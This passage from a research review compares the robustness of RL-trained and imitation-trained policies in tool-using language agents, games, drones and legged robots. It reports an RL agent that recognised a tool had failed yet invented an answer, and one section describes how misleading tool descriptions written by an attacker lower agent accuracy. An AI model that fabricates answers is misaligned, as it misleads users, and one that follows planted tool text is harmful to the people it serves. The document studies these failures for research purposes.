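Relative robustness can also fall while performance improves. When the familiar distance tool changed its function, the RL agent's accuracy was 49.9 per cent early in training and 68.2 per cent at the end. Its normal accuracy rose more, so the share the agent kept under the change fell from 92 to 75 per cent.

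Lv and colleagues also gave the agents tasks that were impossible because a necessary tool had failed. The SFT agent refused to answer in only 0.2 per cent of these tasks. The RL agent often recognised the failure but invented an answer anyway. In one case, it noted that the distance tool was unavailable and then told the user to assume a distance of 10,000 metres. Its training rewarded correct answers in the right format, and every training task had a correct answer, so refusing never earned a reward. This failure therefore comes partly from the reward and the choice of training tasks.

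The researchers repeated many of these tests with a real driving-distance service instead of the simulated tool and found the same trends.

Varied training helps with changes to tools, but it may not prepare an agent for every kind of change. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) gives the example of a weather agent trained with several sets of tool names. The agent copes when its forecast tool is renamed, but overlooks a newly added, cheaper forecast tool. The paper proposes replacing tool names with neutral labels during training, as part of a method that improved robustness to changes not encountered in training.

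### Text that an attacker could write

Language-model agents read tool descriptions, web pages and messages that other people can write. An attacker can therefore influence such an agent without access to its software, much as an opponent in a game can influence a policy through its own movements.

Lv and colleagues describe the changed function in the tool test as adversarial, though it is a mild example. They kept the distance tool's familiar name but rewrote its description to say that it always returns the distance between Beijing and Shanghai. Another tool, with an unfamiliar name, now does the original job. An agent that reads the descriptions can still solve the task, but the RL agent's accuracy fell from 91.4 to 68.7 per cent and the SFT agent's from 82.3 to 49.8 per cent.

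These figures do not measure how often an attacker could make the agent do something harmful. The misleading text does not give the agent a new goal, and nobody optimised it against these models. A deliberate search for harmful text could have a larger effect.

### Whether RL generalises better than imitation

The best-known evidence for an advantage of RL comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. Training uses compass directions, which the test replaces with commands such as "left" and "slightly right".

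Chu and colleagues first trained the model with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows results under the changed conditions, as the percentage of correct steps in the navigation rows with new commands and the percentage of tasks solved in all other rows.

| Changed condition | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
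|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New commands, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New commands, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) improved every score, while supervised fine-tuning lowered every score. But the RL gains with new card values were small and depended on the number of tries. During RL training, a program checked whether the model's answer was right, and the model received the result and could try again. The gain was 6.0 points with ten checks and 0.5 points with one.

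Lin, Sang and colleagues argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) that the problem lies in the examples used for SFT. They trained models to solve Sokoban puzzles with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use letters or numbers instead. Models trained with ordinary SFT solved no puzzles under the new instructions.

As a control, Lin and colleagues kept the new instructions in the prompt but changed the game so that it accepted only the old commands. The Qwen model then solved 93 per cent of the puzzles, which shows that it could still play Sokoban but ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training. They tried two remedies: replacing the commands with random words in each training example, and adding written reasoning to the example solutions.

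| Training of the Qwen model | Original commands | Letters | Numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied commands | 91% | 92% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 97% | 98% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 76% | 69% | 10% |

SFT with both remedies beat RL in every column. It also did better in most versions of the card game, though RL did better with five cards for one of the two models. The comparison slightly favours SFT in some respects, because only the SFT models were trained on varied commands, and the written reasoning came from another model that had been trained with RL on the same tasks. The researchers also selected the best version of each model by its average score on most of these tests.

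Lv and colleagues obtained a similar improvement in tool use by adding examples with errors, renamed tools and impossible tasks to the SFT data. The SFT agent then refused 99.6 per cent of impossible tasks, up from 0.2 per cent.

In the newest reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that RL usually learns from much more data than SFT. In their experiment, RL used eight attempted solutions to each mathematics problem, while SFT initially used one correct solution. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 sets of tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem did worse than RL.

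When Hou and colleagues matched the total number of attempts at about 138,000, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generalised as well as RL. Including incorrect solutions in the training data helped, perhaps because many contain some correct steps. The best mixture took 90 per cent of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from a larger model. A model trained on this mixture generalised better than the RL-trained model. Student policies trained by Weltevrede and colleagues could also outperform the policy they copied.

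Some of the original gap may reflect how the models presented their answers. The model trained on one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Guessing would score far higher, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the result.

The two replies cast doubt on the claim that imitation must generalise worse than RL. RL has the practical advantage of producing varied examples suited to the model as it learns, while SFT needs them from another source. In both replies, much of the best data came from an RL-trained model. The mathematics results concern single answers, so they may not apply to agents that act over many steps.

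### Robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action* (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually adapt it to a new task by SFT on recordings of a person operating the robot. These recordings are expensive, and a policy that copies them can fail when a small error puts the robot in a position that no recording shows.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, compared three ways of training two VLA models, OpenVLA and π0.5, to control a robot arm. One used only 20 to 50 human demonstrations per task. Another added 1,000 simulated demonstrations. The last started from the same combined data and continued with RL in the simulator, while still imitating the real demonstrations:

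total loss = RL loss + β × imitation loss on real demonstrations.

The constant β controls how closely the policy keeps to the human examples. Without the second term, practice in the simulator could erase what the policy had learned about real images and movements. The table gives success rates on the real robot.

| Model and task | Real demonstrations | Real and simulated demonstrations | With RL added |
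|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four tasks | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5, average of four tasks | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |
| π0.5, picking up and placing an object | 71.9% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| π0.5, opening a drawer | 0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

Shi and colleagues tested generalisation on the pick-and-place task with π0.5, where the three versions performed most similarly under normal conditions. They replaced the objects with new kinds and, in a separate test, started the arm in positions outside the training range. The version trained only on real demonstrations performed much worse under both changes. Simulated demonstrations helped, and the version with RL had the highest success rate and the smallest drops.

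More varied images alone did not produce the same benefit. On the normal version of the task, a policy trained on real recordings with artificially altered scenery succeeded in 67.2 per cent of attempts, while one trained only in a simulator with many different backgrounds succeeded in 10.9 per cent.

The comparison supports adding RL in simulation to imitation, but it does not isolate the effect of RL, because the RL version also had more practice than the others and kept learning from human demonstrations. Shi and colleagues trained one model for each condition and tested it in two sessions. In the normal pick-and-place task, the RL version succeeded about six more times in 64 attempts than the version with only real demonstrations. Neither test of generalisation involved an attack.

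### Several stages of training contribute to a failure

RL is only one possible cause of these models' failures. Lv and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B before training it on their tools. Padding the requests with irrelevant text cut its accuracy from 29.3 to 14.0 per cent, a loss of more than half, while the RL agent lost a third. The RL agent's sensitivity to such text may therefore come partly from earlier training, even though it lost more than the SFT agent.

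The choice of SFT before RL can also limit what RL achieves. When Chu and colleagues omitted SFT, the model gave such rambling answers that RL could not improve it. When they used too much SFT, the model kept applying the old card rule, and RL could not correct this. Liu and colleagues found that SFT on a mixture of environments protected the model's skills in those environments during later RL, but performance dropped significantly in environments the mixture had left out.

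To find out how much RL contributes to a model's weaknesses, researchers need to run the same test before and after each stage of training. Testing only the finished model doesn't show whether RL introduced a weakness or failed to remove an existing one.

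## Records from physical machines and open play

Public matches and real machines expose policies to conditions that researchers might not think to include in an experiment, such as a loose cable or an opponent with an odd strategy. Several things change at once in these settings, so a single loss may be due to a weakness in the policy, a stronger opponent or a broken part. Developers also decide which results to publish. The most useful records therefore include the number of attempts and the cause of each failure.

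### The first Dota 2 bot

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, while streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march towards the enemy. In 2017 OpenAI trained a bot for the one-against-one version, mainly by self-play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results against professionals during one week in August, including 10–0 against Arteezy, 2–0 against the former world champion Dendi, and 6–0 against Sumail, who called the bot unbeatable.

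At a tournament that week, OpenAI invited players to beat the bot by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

- Some players repeatedly made the bot's creeps chase them around the map, until the bot lost its tower.
- Others bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, killed it early, and used that lead to kill it again.
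- A few very skilled players landed three to five hits with a difficult spell in the opening moments.

The first method creates a situation that rarely arises when the bot plays against itself. The last is closer to ordinary good play. OpenAI's post does not give the number of human wins, so the event shows that players could find weaknesses but not how many attempts they needed.

A professional player, Pajkatt, had already won one of three games by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. The bot was normally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against anyone with an early wand. Pajkatt lured it into a fight and then healed. OpenAI then added this purchase to the training games. The company expected similar repairs to work for the other exploits in one-against-one play, but wrote that the five-against-five game would need a system able to handle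 "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never seen.

### OpenAI Five's public games

OpenAI Five, the successor for full-team games, lost both of the 2018 matches against professionals that OpenAI describes in *The International 2018 results*. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it with PPO over ten months (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

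Berner and colleagues did not think that one match against champions proved that OpenAI Five understood the game broadly, so they opened it to the public for four days to find out whether unusual play could exploit it consistently. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 (0.6 per cent), to 29 different teams. Its wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes before play had begun. Without those games, the loss rate is 1.0 per cent.

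One team won 10 of the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Engadget adds that three other teams won three in a row, which does not quite fit OpenAI's count of 29 winning teams, since the remaining 25 would then have shared 23 wins. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the ten wins came in a row and that the team kept split-pushing, a strategy of attacking several parts of the map at once instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. Berner and colleagues observe that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing may have kept it from playing the kind of game it played best.

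If the policy had had the same 0.6 per cent chance of losing every game, ten losses in a row would have been practically impossible. The team must have been much stronger than most, or have found a weakness it could use repeatedly, or both. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24 per cent of their games. That figure overstates how vulnerable the policy was to a typical strong team, because it leaves out every strong team that never won.

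The overall loss rate shows that most people could not beat OpenAI Five quickly. It is weaker evidence that the policy's weaknesses were hard to find, because the average team played only 2.3 games and had little time to study the policy or copy a successful strategy. The rules also protected the policy from some unfamiliar situations. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed items that let one player control several units.

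Berner and colleagues also trained a second version of OpenAI Five from scratch, called Rerun, with about a fifth of the computation. It beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of games. By the measure used for KataGo, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least 48 percentage points out of a possible 50. Rerun was probably a better player in general, whereas the KataGo attacker was a poor player with one effective trick. Even so, the result shows that a policy can win 99.4 per cent of its games against the public and still have a lot of room for improvement.

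### AlphaStar's matches

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, learned first by imitating human games and then by RL. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program drew its agents from a mixture of strategies and used none of them twice. The professionals therefore had little chance to learn the habits of a single policy.

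MaNa then won an exhibition match against a prototype. The earlier agents had received information about all visible units at once, while the prototype had to move a camera around the map as a person does. It had also trained for only seven days. The loss could have been due to the camera, the short training or a weakness that MaNa had noticed, and one game is not enough to tell which.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how the final version trained in a league of policies. The league included *exploiters*, which were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. This resembles the repeated attack and defence that Tseng and colleagues later tried with KataGo. In tests on one map, adding exploiters raised the main agents' internal rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

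Vinyals and colleagues tested the final AlphaStar agents on the game's official online server, with 30 games for each of its three races. AlphaStar's ratings placed it above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. It played under anonymous accounts, so most opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

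DeepMind had stopped an earlier round of testing after 50 games because the program's anonymity was compromised. Stopping protected the estimate of AlphaStar's ordinary strength, but it also ended the test just as opponents could have started to prepare for AlphaStar specifically. In DeepMind's second post called *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said that, as a professional, he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". A ladder rating averages results against opponents who meet the policy once or twice, so it cannot show what a professional who knew those weaknesses could do over a hundred games.

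### From simulation to a real machine

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played against the public in the same games they had trained on. A robot's policy, however, usually trains in a simulator, because trial and error on a real machine would take too long and would break it. The simulated robot's movements and sensor readings inevitably differ from the real machine's.

A common remedy is *domain randomisation*. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new values for physical quantities such as motor strength, air resistance or friction. If ξ stands for one set of values, training looks for the policy with the highest average return over all of them:

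max over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ].

Suppose a drone's drag coefficient is nominally 1.0 and training varies it by up to 50 per cent. The policy then trains on values from 0.5 to 1.5, so a real drone with a coefficient of 1.3 falls within that range. This method helps only with the quantities that the developers chose to vary. Because it maximises average performance, it also gives little weight to rare combinations of values, including those an attacker would pick.

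Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, instead corrected the simulator with measurements. They flew their drone, Swift, around the real race track and recorded where its movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions, then added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. The corrections make the simulator more accurate for that drone on that track, but may be wrong elsewhere.

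### Drone racing

Swift raced three human champions in 2022 using only its onboard sensors and computer. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it flew more slowly. Swift could not observe its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. Human pilots can often keep flying after a crash, but Swift had not been trained to recover from one. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that its vision could fail if the lighting or surroundings changed.

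In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi whose organisers allowed no external tracking. It beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, although neither drone recorded a finishing time in the final. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Delft drone worked. Conventional software and an image-processing network estimated the drone's position from one camera and a motion sensor. A small policy, trained with PPO and randomised physics, turned that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second.

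The randomised training seems to have worked. On the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed from the simulator's standard values, sometimes by more than 30 per cent, but the drone stayed stable. The team's most cautious policy succeeded in 88 per cent of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from development work or faulty hardware.

The crashes that Bahnam and colleagues analysed in detail had causes outside the simulated physics:

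- In hard turns, thrust and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and its false readings corrupted the position estimate. The policy that won the time trial crashed in two of its first four flights for this reason. The team then replaced such readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the policy completed its next three flights.
- Camera cables bent under acceleration and touched other components, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images across ten flights. The drone once completed the track with half of its images corrupted. It crashed when the camera failed entirely, and again when 75 per cent of the images were corrupted.
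- In a race between four autonomous drones, it flew into a slower one because it had no means of detecting other drones.

Three flights are too few to prove that the accelerometer repair worked, since a policy that crashes half the time has a one-in-eight chance of completing three in a row. A recording of an earlier crash provides better evidence. With the correction, the software's estimate followed the drone's real path into the gate, which the original estimate had failed to do.

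In simulation, with every physical value varied by up to 30 per cent, the team's policies completed about 90 per cent of flights. Simulated lap times were close to the real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crashes poorly because the simulator did not reproduce errors in the vision system. A simulator can therefore accurately reproduce a policy's performance when nothing goes wrong and still omit the main causes of its failures.

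Later work has addressed collisions with rivals. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, a 2025 paper, trained two drones in simulation with a reward for winning, and the drones raced each other in reality without further training. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four drones at once. Their policy observes its rivals' positions and speeds, and it trained against a league of its own earlier versions and policies trained in other ways. The human pilot was Marvin Schaepper, a Swiss champion who had also raced Swift. The table gives the average share of a three-lap race that each completed before crashing, with the number of individual flights in brackets.

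| Race | League-trained policy | Human champion |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% (13) | 100% (10) |
| One policy against the human | 100% (5) | 53% (5) |
| Three copies of the policy against the human | 92% (12) | 58% (4) |
| Four copies of the policy | 91% (12) | – |

Schaepper never crashed when flying alone, and Geles and colleagues attribute his crashes against other drones to the risks he took while trying to catch up. The table therefore does not prove that he was worse at avoiding other drones. All the real races took place on one track, and external cameras tracked every drone's position for the policy. This removed most of the sensor problems that had caused crashes in Abu Dhabi.

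The evidence that varied opponents helped comes from simulation, where Geles and colleagues compared several kinds of training. When four copies of a policy that had trained alone raced each other, they had an 85 per cent chance of a collision at the first gate because they all chose the same line. Four policies that had trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, but each completed only about 60 per cent of the race against copies of itself, because it had learned to fit in with particular partners. The league-trained policy completed about 90 per cent of the race with four drones and 56 per cent with eight drones, twice the number it had trained with.

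### Attacks on a four-legged robot

Unplanned faults caused the drone failures. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, instead searched for small disturbances that would make ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms, fall over. Their main target was a controller from a mission in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. The controller had been trained for caves and snowy mountains, and it rarely failed in practice.

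Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker with PPO in simulation. It could change the robot's speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify the robot's readings of its tilt and heading by up to 3 degrees, and push its feet with a force of up to 15 newtons. A limit on how fast these values could change and a penalty for abrupt behaviour kept the disturbances realistic. They had to reward the attacker for making the robot fall, because when they only reversed the sign of the controller's own reward, the attacker made the robot walk badly but did not topple it.

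None of the three kinds of disturbance could topple the simulated robot alone, but any two together could. The researchers could not reproduce the pushes on the real robot, so they combined false orientation readings with changed commands. With reading errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, and the researchers stopped it before it hit the floor. It stayed upright when the errors were limited to 2 degrees. The simulation had predicted both outcomes.

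Errors of this size also occur without an attacker. When the robot walked across a flat indoor floor, its estimate of its orientation was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees. The controller had rarely failed, probably because ordinary errors do not follow the attacker's carefully timed sequence. The test shows that errors within the normal range can make the robot fall, but not how often this would happen in normal use.

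Shi, Zhang and colleagues made the controller more robust by continuing its training in simulation, with a 5 per cent chance of meeting the attacker in place of random disturbances. Newly trained attackers then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood these attackers while an operator pushed it. It kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost its balance under the original controller. In simulation, the retrained controller followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

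This is a better outcome than for KataGo, where new attackers kept succeeding. But retraining can still leave a gap. In one experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues retrained a simpler controller against an attacker that could push sideways in only one direction. A new attacker that could push both ways then toppled the controller, mostly by pushing from the side left out of the retraining.

The simpler controller was also tested against both people and a learned attacker. In 1,000 trials of each of four standard tests with random pushes, the simulated robot never fell, while a learned attacker with the same maximum force toppled it every time. The researchers then asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make it fall, using joysticks to push it and change its commands. Each had five minutes, and only three succeeded. Their attacks took an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, compared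 with 1.4 seconds for a learned attacker working under similar limits. OpenAI Five could therefore have serious weaknesses despite its low loss rate against the public, since a person with a few minutes or a few games may miss a weakness that a program finds easily.

### Ordinary service and malicious attacks

The four-legged robot's controller worked in a demanding real environment before anyone attacked it, and the retrained version crossed rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and stony mountain roads. Swift recorded 483 laps in a week. These records show that a policy trained in simulation can work reliably in the real world under suitable conditions. However, they cover only days of flying and a competition mission, and a rare failure might appear only after months of service.

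None of these cases was a malicious attack. OpenAI had invited the players who beat its bots, and the people who unbalanced the ANYmal were testing its safety. Fan and colleagues were not acting maliciously when they drove a small robot car off its track, and neither were the people who beat Go programs. These results show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone attacks a policy in use.

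A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. A company whose robot has been sabotaged has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Or it may not know about the sabotage, because an orientation error of 3 degrees looks like an ordinary sensor fault and the robot's own log would contain only the false reading. Shi, Zhang and colleagues needed a separate motion-capture system to find the error on their own robot, and few robots work where one is installed.

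Even if attacks really are rare, the reason may be that few people attempt them, not that the policies are robust. Someone who can alter a robot's sensor readings often has simpler ways to do damage. As with AlphaStar's anonymous games, a policy's record is evidence about how well it resists attack only if capable people have had the time, the access and a reason to try.
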